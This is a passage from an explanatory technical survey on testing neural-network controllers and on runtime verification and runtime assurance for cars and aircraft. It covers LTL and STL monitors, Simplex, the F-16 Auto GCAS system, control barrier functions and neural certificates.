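A high count of mistakes can also be misleading, because thousands of reported mistakes may all be variations on a few starting images. Vekariya and colleagues measured the share of starting images from which each method had produced at least one mistake. The share was only 7% for the strategy used by TensorFuzz, an established tool, compared with 65% for the strategy used by DeepHunter, a competing tool, and 78% for the team's own.

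### Good predictions do not guarantee good driving

Most generators for driving networks run offline and look for wrong predictions. Ul Haq and colleagues examined whether these test results match what happens when the network drives. They used the same three steering networks and generated 90 simulated scenarios with varied roads, traffic, weather and surroundings. Like SMIRK's 25 scenarios, these covered every pair of settings.

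In the offline test, each network predicted steering angles for a fixed sequence of images, and it passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car, which passed if it stayed within about one metre of the centre of its lane. The team chose the thresholds to match, because a steering error of 2.5 degrees at 30 kilometres per hour moves a car about one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds. The numbers of scenarios were as follows:

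| Network | Passed both tests | Passed offline only | Passed closed-loop only | Failed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In almost every disagreement, the offline test passed a network that drove too far from the centre. This happened in 57 of the 72 scenarios in which Chauffeur drove too far from the centre. The two exceptions were borderline, and Ul Haq and colleagues attribute them to roads too short for the car to drift any further.

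The difference arises because small errors accumulate, which only the closed-loop test can show. In one scenario, the network's error stayed below one degree in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) also warns that average prediction error is a poor guide to how a driving network performs in the field.

Offline tests need far fewer resources, so Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which they would be sufficient, such as straight roads or dry weather. They ran more than 700 scenarios in about 350 hours of simulation, but no rule they found was more than 71% accurate at predicting whether offline and online tests would agree.

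The exact percentages may not apply to better networks, because all three networks failed the closed-loop test in at least 80% of the scenarios. Many of those scenarios had weather that does not appear in the real test images. The results also depend on the thresholds, although the team reports that a stricter offline limit does not change the conclusion. A steering network is an especially demanding case because each of its outputs affects the next image. SMIRK's pedestrian detector affects the images only once the car brakes, so its errors have less chance to build up. Ul Haq and colleagues expect offline testing to be enough for a system that only warns the driver.

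### How often will the system fail?

Even with a perfect simulator, test generation would not show how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic, because test generators look for failures and do not sample ordinary traffic. Finding 300 crashes in 1,000 simulated runs does not mean the car has a 30% chance of crashing on its next trip, since a better search might have found 600 crashes with the same car.

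The overall probability of failure depends on how often each kind of situation *s* occurs as well as on how the system handles it:

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{failure}\mid s).$$

Test generation can find situations in which a system is likely to fail, but it doesn't measure how often those situations occur in operation. Suppose it finds that a car always hits a pedestrian who runs out from behind a parked van at dusk. This flaw alone makes the car unfit for the road if cars meet such a pedestrian once every 10,000 kilometres, but it barely affects the accident rate if they do so once every billion kilometres, and the test result is the same in both cases.

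Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish evidence that testing can find failures from evidence about risk in operation, which also requires an argument about how the tests represent real driving. Running more tests does not automatically provide that argument. If every test uses the same flawed model of rain, a thousand passes may all be wrong for the same reason, and no number of passes in daylight shows how the system performs at night. Driving on real roads avoids these problems, but the team notes that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. A software update can then require new evidence.

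## How does runtime verification work for conventional safety-critical software?

Runtime verification checks a system while it works, by comparing its observed behaviour with a formal specification and reporting any violation.

The name "runtime verification" comes from a workshop held in 2001. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu, at NASA's Ames Research Center, did some of the early work, including a tool that checked single runs of Java programs against formal rules. The idea grew out of model checking, which examines every possible execution of a model of a system and can therefore prove that none of them breaks a rule. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) compares the two methods. Model checking needs a suitable model, and the number of states to explore is often huge. Runtime verification checks only the execution taking place, so it works even without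 a model of the system, but it proves nothing about other executions.

Leucker and Schallhart describe a monitor left in the finished product as "testing forever", and they give several reasons to monitor software that has already passed its checks. The real program may behave slightly differently from its model. Parts of it may come from a library without source code. A proof may also rest on assumptions about the environment that can be checked only in operation.

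### From a written rule to a verdict

Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace (a sequence of observations) and yields a verdict. Engineers usually write the rule that the trace must satisfy, and a tool generates the monitor from it.

PyMOP, a tool for Python, illustrates the whole process. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its rules, which concerns a known security hole. A program should not check whether it has permission to open a file and then open it, because an attacker can swap the file between the two steps.

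PyMOP compiles this rule into a small state machine. A permission check moves the machine from its starting state to a "checked" state, and opening the file from there moves it to a "violation" state. The tool then instruments the program, altering it so that every permission check and file opening sends an event to the monitor. As the program runs, these events move the machine between states. If it reaches the violation state, PyMOP prints a message, though a developer could attach recovery code instead. The team found the flaw in mycli, a popular command-line tool for databases, this way, in a function that read passwords from a file. Its developers accepted a fix.

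The monitor also has to track each file separately. If a program checks file A and opens file B, it has done nothing wrong, but a single state machine that received both events would report a violation. PyMOP therefore splits the trace by file and runs a separate copy of the state machine for each.

A monitor can observe a program without changing it. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* describes robots whose software components publish messages on shared channels. Any number of components can read these channels, so a monitor can subscribe like any other component. For a drone, the messages might contain its GPS position, orientation and mission status. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes a design for safety-critical embedded systems in which an external monitor reads the messages on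 the bus, the shared wiring that the system's parts use to communicate.

Runtime verification ends with the verdict, whatever the source of the events. Designers decide separately how the system should respond to a violation, for example by switching to a fallback.

### A braking rule, step by step

Most safety rules concern order and timing. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced for reasoning about programs. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

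- **G** *p* (always): *p* holds now and at every later step.
- **F** *p* (eventually): *p* holds now or at some later step.
- **X** *p* (next): *p* holds at the next step.
- *p* **U** *q* (until): *q* holds now or at some later step, and *p* holds at every step before that.

Take the rule that whenever the sensors report an obstacle within 30 metres, the car brakes within three steps. Let *o* stand for "the sensors report an obstacle within 30 metres" and *b* for "the brake is on". With an arrow for "implies" and ∨ for "or", the rule is

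$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(o\rightarrow(b\vee\mathbf{X}b\vee\mathbf{XX}b\vee\mathbf{XXX}b)\bigr).$$

LTL was designed for infinite traces, while a monitor has seen only a finite beginning. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this by allowing three verdicts. For a rule φ and the trace *u* observed so far, the verdict is

$$[u\models\varphi]=\begin{cases}\text{true}&\text{if every continuation of }u\text{ satisfies }\varphi,\\ \text{false}&\text{if no continuation of }u\text{ satisfies }\varphi,\\ \text{not yet known}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

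Here is an invented trace of ten steps for the braking rule:

| Step | Nearest reported obstacle | Brake | Steps left in which to brake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 m | off | no deadline | not yet known |
| 2 | 28 m | off | 3 | not yet known |
| 3 | 26 m | off | 2 | not yet known |
| 4 | 25 m | on | no deadline | not yet known |
| 5 | 34 m | off | no deadline | not yet known |
| 6 | 29 m | off | 3 | not yet known |
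| 7 | 27 m | off | 2 | not yet known |
| 8 | 25 m | off | 1 | not yet known |
| 9 | 23 m | off | 0 | false |
| 10 | 22 m | on | no longer matters | false |

The report at step 2 starts a countdown. The report at step 3 still places the obstacle within 30 metres, but its deadline is later, so the monitor only has to store the earliest deadline. Braking at step 4 satisfies all the open reports. The next countdown starts at step 6 and runs out at step 9 without any braking. No later event can undo this violation, including the braking at step 10, so the verdict is false from step 9 on.

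The verdict was still "not yet known" at step 4, although the car had done everything right. Bauer and colleagues insist on this third value because "true" would be misleading when the next steps might break the rule. The verdict on the braking rule can never be "true" while the trip might continue.

Other rules can, including one that Bauer and colleagues describe for C++ programs. These programs create some of their global objects in an undefined order before the main part starts. If a thread (a strand of the program that runs in parallel with others) starts too early, it may rely on an object that does not exist yet. The rule is therefore that no thread starts until initialisation is complete, or ¬*spawn* **U** *init*, where ¬ means "not". The verdict is false if a thread starts before then. Once initialisation finishes without that happening, the verdict is true whatever happens later,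 so the monitor can switch off.

With a complete recording, an engineer may prefer a plain yes or no. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) uses a convention in which anything required to happen eventually must happen before the recording ends. Under that convention, a recording of the trip that stopped after step 8 would break the braking rule, even though the car still had a step left. The three-valued monitor would reach no verdict on the same recording.

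### How a tool builds the monitor

For the braking rule, a monitor needs only five states: no open deadline, three steps left, two steps left, one step left and rule broken. A programmer could write this monitor in a few minutes. For more complicated rules, Bauer and colleagues give a general procedure that builds the monitor from the formula alone.

The procedure starts with two automata (state machines), one that accepts every infinite trace that satisfies the rule and one that accepts every infinite trace that breaks it. It then marks the states in each automaton from which an accepted trace is still possible. If a finite trace can no longer reach a marked state in the first automaton, no continuation will satisfy the rule, and the verdict is false. If it can no longer reach one in the second, no continuation will break the rule, and the verdict is true. While both outcomes remain possible,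 the verdict is "not yet known". Finally, the procedure combines the two automata into one and removes redundant states.

The result is the smallest deterministic monitor for the rule, and it reports a violation at the first step where one becomes unavoidable. But in the worst case, its number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues avoid part of this growth by tracking the possible states as the system runs, instead of building the combined machine in advance. Generating a monitor efficiently matters less than running it efficiently, because the tool generates it only once.

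Another method, formula progression, rewrites the rule after each step as the condition that the remaining steps must satisfy. After step 6 in the table, the rule becomes "brake within the next three steps, and keep obeying the original rule". After step 7, the limit drops to two steps, and after step 9 nothing can satisfy the condition, so it becomes "false". *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) proves that this method gives the right verdicts, with definitions and proofs checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

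### Rules that no monitor can settle

Some reasonable requirements, such as "every request is eventually granted", never produce a verdict. After any finite trace, the system might still grant every request, which would satisfy the requirement, or ignore one forever, which would violate it. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example, a requirement that a drone arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often.

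Adding a deadline makes it possible for a finite trace to refute the rule. If the system must grant every request within ten steps, a single request still waiting after the tenth step refutes the rule. No finite trace can confirm it, since a later request could still miss the deadline, but a monitor only needs a refutation to raise an alarm.

Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no continuation of it can lead to a true or false verdict. Following Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, they define a rule as monitorable if it has no ugly traces, which means a definite verdict must still be possible whatever has happened so far. For the request rule without a deadline, every trace is ugly, including the empty one.

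A monitor can miss some violations of a monitorable rule. For example, the rule that a car never hits anything and eventually reaches its destination is monitorable, because at any moment a collision would prove that the car had broken it. But a car that circles the block forever also breaks the rule, and the monitor never reports it. To be sure of catching every violation, engineers need a safety property, meaning a rule for which every violation becomes certain after finitely many steps. The braking rule and the request rule with a deadline are both safety properties.

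Even then, a verdict of "false" may come too late to be useful. In the braking example, it arrived when the obstacle was 23 metres away. In *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, Maler recommends watching for signs that a violation is approaching instead, for instance by flagging a customer whose request has waited a while but could still be granted in time. The braking monitor could warn at step 8, with one step left.

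### From yes or no to a distance

LTL deals with statements that are true or false at separate steps. Cars and aircraft also have quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for such quantities. Its rules can compare a measured quantity with a number, and its operators carry time limits in seconds, so an engineer can write "within three seconds" without counting steps.

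STL also has a second reading, in which a rule yields a number called the robustness score. For the rule that the distance *d* to the vehicle ahead stays at or above 10 metres, the score is the smallest margin over the whole period:

$$\rho=\min_t\,\bigl(d(t)-10\bigr).$$

For a drive with one reading per second, the calculation might look like this:

| Time | Distance | Distance minus 10 | Smallest margin so far |
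|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 18.0 m | 8.0 m | 8.0 m |
| 1 s | 14.5 m | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 2 s | 12.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 3 s | 10.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 4 s | 11.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| 5 s | 13.0 m | 3.0 m | 0.5 m |

The score is 0.5 metres, so the car narrowly obeyed the rule. If the reading at three seconds had been 9.2 metres, the score would have been −0.8 metres and the car would have broken the rule by that distance. A positive score always means that the signal satisfies the rule, and a negative score always means that the signal breaks it.

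According to Bartocci and colleagues, if a signal satisfies a rule with a certain score, every other signal that differs from it by less than that score at each moment also satisfies the rule. So if the distance sensor in the example was always off by less than 0.5 metres, the true distance also stayed above 10 metres.

More complicated rules are scored by replacing each logical operator with an arithmetic one. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For the rule that the distance reaches at least 12 metres at some point between three and five seconds, the margins are −1.5, −1 and 1, so the score is 1 metre. If the car has to obey both rules, the score is the smaller value, 0.5. When a rule combines metres with metres per second, the minimum compares unlike quantities,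 so engineers have to choose a common scale.

The final score isn't known during the drive, but one method that Bartocci and colleagues describe calculates the range in which it must lie. After two seconds in the example, the score can be at most 2 metres, and it has no lower limit because the distance could still drop sharply. Once the upper end of the range is negative, the rule is certainly broken. The three verdicts are therefore special cases of the range. A falling score can also serve as an early warning.

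The calculation is fast. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, by Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, gives an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the length of the signal, so a recording twice as long takes about twice as long to check.

The robustness score closely resembles the fitness functions that test generators use, such as the smallest time to collision in a simulated drive, because part of the research on monitors has served testing. Bartocci and colleagues say that most of the techniques they survey come from checking simulations during design, when the system may not physically exist yet. Maler says his favourite interpretation of "runtime verification" used to be simulation with formal rules. This overlap is another reason why papers are hard to classify as either monitoring or testing.

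### Monitors for aircraft and spacecraft

The best-known tools for safety-critical systems were developed for flight. One of them, R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, and Unobtrusive Unit), checks rules written in temporal logic. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes how it works. A signal-processing stage filters the sensor readings and turns them into simple statements, such as whether a value is above a threshold. Temporal-logic observers then check these statements against the rules. A further stage can estimate the probable cause of a fault. R2U2 typically updates its results once or ten times a second.

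The logics that R2U2 supports include mission-time LTL, in which every temporal operator has a finite time limit. A rule such as "every request is eventually granted" must therefore include a deadline, and the monitor can always decide by a known step whether a rule holds. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) cites uses of this kind of monitoring on NASA's humanoid robot Robonaut2, in the control system of a sounding rocket (a small research rocket) and in the communications of a CubeSat (a miniature satellite).

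With Copilot and RTLola, the engineer instead writes equations over streams of data. An input stream might contain the distance to another aircraft at each moment. One equation calculates the closing speed by subtracting the current distance from the previous one and dividing by the time between them. Another uses that speed to calculate the time to collision, and a trigger raises an alarm when the result falls below, say, 20 seconds. This suits rules that involve arithmetic, which are clumsy to express in LTL. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) develops an RTLola monitor for a similar task, detecting aircraft that might interfere with a drone's flight path.

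*Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that engineers have integrated both Copilot and R2U2 into an aircraft. RTLola and its predecessor Lola have longer case histories. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried Lola on its ARTIS family of unmanned research aircraft. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) reports that this work improved the development process as well as checking the system. The experience also led to changes in the language. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues wrote rules for ARTIS that described hazardous situations and system failures. Their tool analysed the rules for consistency and resource use, then translated them into a monitor on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure.

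The most commercial example comes from Volocopter, a maker of electric multi-rotor aircraft. According to *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), the project drew the monitor's rules from aviation safety standards and the company's internal requirements. A monitor here has to go through the same development process as other safety-critical components, so every change to it is expensive. The team therefore placed a translation layer between the aircraft and the monitor, so either could change with little effect on the other. In a test flight, the monitor sent its results to the remote pilot's ground station. It did not control the aircraft, and the team presents automatic reactions as a later step.

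Since a faulty monitor can miss a violation or report one that did not occur, several groups also check the monitors. Copilot can pass its generated monitors to a model checker, but *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that this rules out only certain arithmetic errors and does not show that the monitor implements the right rule. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 project towards a safe, verified version of R2U2 for embedded systems, written in Rust.

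### What monitoring costs

A monitor uses time and memory, so it can slow down the system it checks if both run on the same computer. In the largest evaluation of runtime monitoring for Python so far, Shen and colleagues ran 290,133 tests from 1,463 open-source projects while PyMOP checked 73 rules at once, and compared the running time with and without monitoring.

The most efficient of four algorithms had a median ratio of 5.8 and a mean of 12.3. Its worst ratio was 849, in a monitored run that took hours. The simplest algorithm had a mean ratio of 34. Such slowdowns are tolerable in overnight testing but would be unacceptable in a car that has to process ten images a second.

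However, the figures do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. PyMOP reacts to calls throughout a program, including its libraries and the Python system itself, and creates thousands of monitors in a typical project. Half of the projects had test suites that normally finish in about a second, so any fixed start-up time makes the ratio look large. The braking monitor reads two signals per step and stores one of five states. On a flight computer, the average slowdown matters less than whether the monitor always finishes each step on time and never runs out of memory. This is why Baumeister and colleagues analyse resource use before the flight, and why both RTLola and R2U2 can run on an FPGA, where the monitor does not take processor time from the flight software.

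False alarms also cost money, because somebody has to investigate them. Shen and colleagues examined 240 distinct violations that PyMOP had reported. They classified 121 (50%) as real bugs and 103 (43%) as false alarms, and could not resolve the other 16. They estimate that inspecting, repairing and reporting the violations took about 200 person-hours. By publication, developers had confirmed or fixed 44 of the bugs and rejected 12 reports. Earlier studies of similar rules in Java had found that about 90% of alarms were false. The 43% and 90% figures are shares of all alarms, so they are not comparable with false alarm rates, which are shares of all harmless cases.

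PyMOP's monitors had worked correctly in these cases. The program had broken the rule as written, or at least appeared to, based on the events the monitor received.

### What a monitor takes for granted

Some of PyMOP's false alarms arose because the monitor missed events, such as file accesses by third-party libraries. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) observe that runtime verification usually assumes full observability, meaning that every event in the rule reaches the monitor. They relax this assumption by giving the monitor a model of the system, from which it can infer some of what it can't observe. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) instead adds more verdicts, including one for when the monitor can determine that it will never observe enough to decide.

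Other false alarms occurred because some rules were too strict. One rule required programs to set a random seed so that results could be reproduced, but some programs did not need reproducible results. Another required a closing step that certain network connections do not need. Shen and colleagues had derived the rules by searching official documentation for words such as "must" and "should", so even rules drawn from good documentation caused false alarms.

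Mistakes creep into short formulas too. He and colleagues give this rule for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, where *h* is the error in its heading:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl((|h|>10^\circ)\;\mathbf{U}_{[0\,\text{s},\,9\,\text{s}]}\;(|h|\le 8^\circ)\bigr).$$

They intend it to raise an alarm if a large heading error persists for more than ten seconds. But under the usual definition of "until", an error of 9 degrees breaks the rule immediately, because it is neither above 10 nor at most 8. Even a monitor that implemented the formula correctly would therefore raise a false alarm when an aircraft smoothly reduced its heading error from 11 degrees to 7.

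The rules don't have to be complete, though. Maler argues that nobody has a full list of requirements that separates a physical system's good behaviours from its bad ones, and that aeroplanes fly without one. A monitor can be useful if it detects only some patterns that call for a response, such as a distance that is shrinking too fast. A violation of the braking rule is a reason for alarm even though the rule doesn't describe good driving as a whole.

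Finally, the readings have to be trustworthy. The robustness score can allow for a slightly inaccurate sensor if engineers know how large its error can be, but it cannot protect against a reading that is entirely wrong. The braking rule applies when the sensors *report* an obstacle within 30 metres, so if they report nothing and the car drives into a pedestrian, the car has still obeyed the rule at every step. Engineers may be able to rule this out with reasonable confidence for a radar whose errors they have measured, but when the report comes from a learned pedestrian detector, the report itself needs checking.

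## What does the system do after an alarm?

A temporal-logic monitor can report that a car has broken the braking rule, but it does not stop the car. Runtime assurance pairs a monitor with a mechanism that switches the system to a trusted fallback after an alarm.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system, while a simple, thoroughly verified controller stands by. A decision rule keeps checking the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a system with the safety of the simple controller and the features of the advanced one. According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, Seto and colleagues proposed the term in 1998, and Lui Sha applied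 the idea to aerospace in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

### When the car has to switch

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is to brake to a stop. The brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, but they take half a second to engage. The car needs this much room:

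$$d_{\text{stop}}=v\,t_{\text{delay}}+\frac{v^2}{2a}=20\times0.5+\frac{20^2}{2\times5}=10+40=50\text{ metres}.$$

The rule must therefore act when the obstacle is at least 50 metres away. If it acts at 40 metres, the car has only 30 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

So the rule has to trigger before something goes wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, separate the states that violate no safety requirement from the smaller set of states in which the system can also avoid violating one later. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

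A real threshold would have to be higher than 50 metres. A rule that runs ten times a second can trigger up to two metres late, which raises the threshold to 52 metres. On a wet road that reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises to about 77 metres. If the car cannot measure grip, engineers have to assume the worst case, and the car will then switch too early on dry roads.

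Switching too early can make the car brake hard unnecessarily. With a threshold of 80 metres, the fallback takes control 1.5 seconds sooner than it would at 50. The car then brakes for pedestrians who would have left its lane during those 1.5 seconds, and the driver behind may not expect it. The learned controller might also have slowed gently or steered around the obstacle. A larger margin therefore reduces the benefit of having an advanced controller.

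### Safety without trusting the network

The stopping-distance calculation uses only the car's speed, the distance to the obstacle and the performance of the brakes, so it doesn't depend on the learned controller. Outside the threshold, braking would still stop the car in time whatever the network has just commanded, and the rule takes over before it is too late to brake.

Engineers therefore do not have to judge whether the network's outputs are right. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds for any primary controller, including a human. The safety proof covers the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so it does not get harder as the network grows. Engineers can also retrain the network without repeating the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still recommends a Simplex layer for vehicles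 and robots that use the newest large general-purpose models.

However, the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the physics and on correct measurements of speed and distance. It fails if the distance comes from a learned detector that has missed the pedestrian. The guarantee also covers only safety. A car whose learned controller kept steering towards obstacles would not hit them, but it would brake for most of the journey. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

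### Fighter aircraft that pull up on their own

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Spoken warnings in the cockpit and radio calls from the instructor had no effect. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

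The decision rule resembles the 50-metre rule, except that the computer simulates the fallback during the flight. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the ground in a stored terrain map, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

The developers worried about needless recoveries as much as about crashes. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

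The requirements for Auto GCAS reflect this concern by ranking "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page gives slightly lower totals. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which the pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities. These figures come from the manufacturer and the Air Force, but they describe years of ordinary flying, whereas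 most evidence on monitors for learned components comes from simulation.

### A standard for aircraft, and a taxiing demonstration

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this design into requirements for unmanned aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, applies to any function that engineers have not developed to the usual aviation standards, including machine learning. It replaced a first edition from 2017.

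F3269 requires the monitor to act at a threshold inside the limits of safe operation, which leaves room for the recovery. If the aircraft still crosses the outer limits, the runtime assurance has failed, even if the alarm came at the threshold. Designers must therefore measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must also work out the set of conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one fallback are effective:

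$$D_{\text{covered}}=\Bigl(\bigcup_i D_{\text{fallback }i}\Bigr)\cap\Bigl(\bigcup_j D_{\text{monitor }j}\Bigr).$$

Suppose an aircraft's monitors work in winds of up to 15 metres per second, but its only fallback, an automatic landing, works in winds of up to 10. The standard then allows the system to operate only in winds of up to 10 metres per second. The limit depends on the fallback, so a better monitor would not change it.

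Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, explain that the monitor, switch and fallback need the level of assurance that the learned function would otherwise have needed. If a failure of that function could be catastrophic, these parts must meet the strictest requirements. The design still makes verification easier, because these parts are simpler than a neural network.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) applies the 2017 edition to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway or taxiway. A neural network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images. Boeing's TaxiNet does the same with a camera on the right wing. Its main requirement is to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

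Cofer's monitors estimate the aircraft's position without the network. One uses GPS, another finds the painted line by conventional image processing, and a third calculates the position from measured accelerations. The system uses whichever estimate is most certain at the time. It then orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, based on the current position and the predicted stopping point. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

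To test the design, Cofer deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and tested on steering at four in the afternoon, while another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These were individual demonstrations with known defects, so they provide little evidence of how often the system would miss a failure or stop for no reason. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, a later talk by Cofer, covers a flight demonstration of runtime assurance for a neural-network collision-avoidance system.

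Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can for a taxiing aircraft, because GPS gives its position and it can stop.

### Correcting single actions

Simplex replaces the whole controller when it switches, whereas a shield checks each action the learned controller proposes and replaces only the unsafe ones. Suppose the car is 52 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its controller proposes to accelerate by 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the car would be 50 metres away and would need 50.9 metres to stop. The shield rejects the acceleration but would allow the car to hold its speed for that tenth of a second. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers also use shields during reinforcement learning, to prevent damage while a controller learns by trial and error.

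A control barrier function gives the limit on each action as an inequality. It assigns a number *B* to every state. The number is negative in all unsafe states, and the inequality prevents it from falling below zero. For the car, *B* can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, *B* = *d* − *v*²/10, if we ignore the half-second delay to keep the algebra short. As *B* gets smaller, it must fall more slowly:

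$$\frac{dB}{dt}+B\ge0.$$

Here the rate limit is set at one per second. The distance shrinks at the speed *v*, and the speed changes by the acceleration *u*, so *dB*/*dt* = −*v* − *vu*/5. Substituting this gives the highest acceleration the car may use:

$$u\le\frac{5B}{v}-5.$$

At 20 metres per second, the limits are as follows:

| Distance to obstacle | *B* | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
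| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

At 60 metres the car may hold its speed but not accelerate, and at 40 metres only full braking is allowed. A filter applies the allowed acceleration closest to the one the learned controller requested. The car therefore starts to slow gently, whereas a simple switch would go straight to full braking. Hobbs and colleagues say that this smoothness requires greater complexity and usually more computing.

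### Checking a learned safety certificate during operation

The barrier function for the car follows from school physics, but finding one for a system with many variables is difficult. Researchers therefore train neural networks, called neural certificates, to act as barrier functions, often together with the controller. A neural certificate can be wrong, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

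Engineers can try to verify the certificate in every possible state before release, but the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, a check of six variables needs a trillion points, while a single path through the same space needs only about 100. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) reduce the work by checking only the states the system could reach soon.

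The monitor works without examining the controller's internals. At each step, it uses the current state and the known limits on the controls to calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach within the look-ahead period. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system continues. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe state for the boundary where the certificate equals zero. The certificate network is linear within small pieces of the state space, so the monitor can check the barrier conditions one piece at a time with simple inequalities. It checks the pieces along the boundary that the system could reach, and triggers the fallback if any of them fails.

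Henzinger and colleagues prove that the alarm comes early enough if each check finishes before the next observation and the monitor looks ahead by at least the time the fallback needs plus two observation intervals. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a fallback that takes four seconds, the monitor must look 4.2 seconds ahead.

They tested the method on a simulated satellite, described by three position and three velocity values, that approaches another while staying inside a permitted region. Verification in advance took 50 seconds for a certificate network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four layers of eight. It found a defect in a network with 16 layers of 16 neurons in six seconds, but reached no result within two hours for one with eight layers of 16.

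The team then ran the monitor from 323 random starting states. It raised no alarms for the two networks that had passed verification. For the 16-layer network, the number of alarms depended heavily on the look-ahead:

| Look-ahead | Runs with an alarm, out of 323 |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 5 |
| 8 seconds | 31 |
| 12 seconds | 68 |
| 16 seconds | 124 |
| 20 seconds | 181 |

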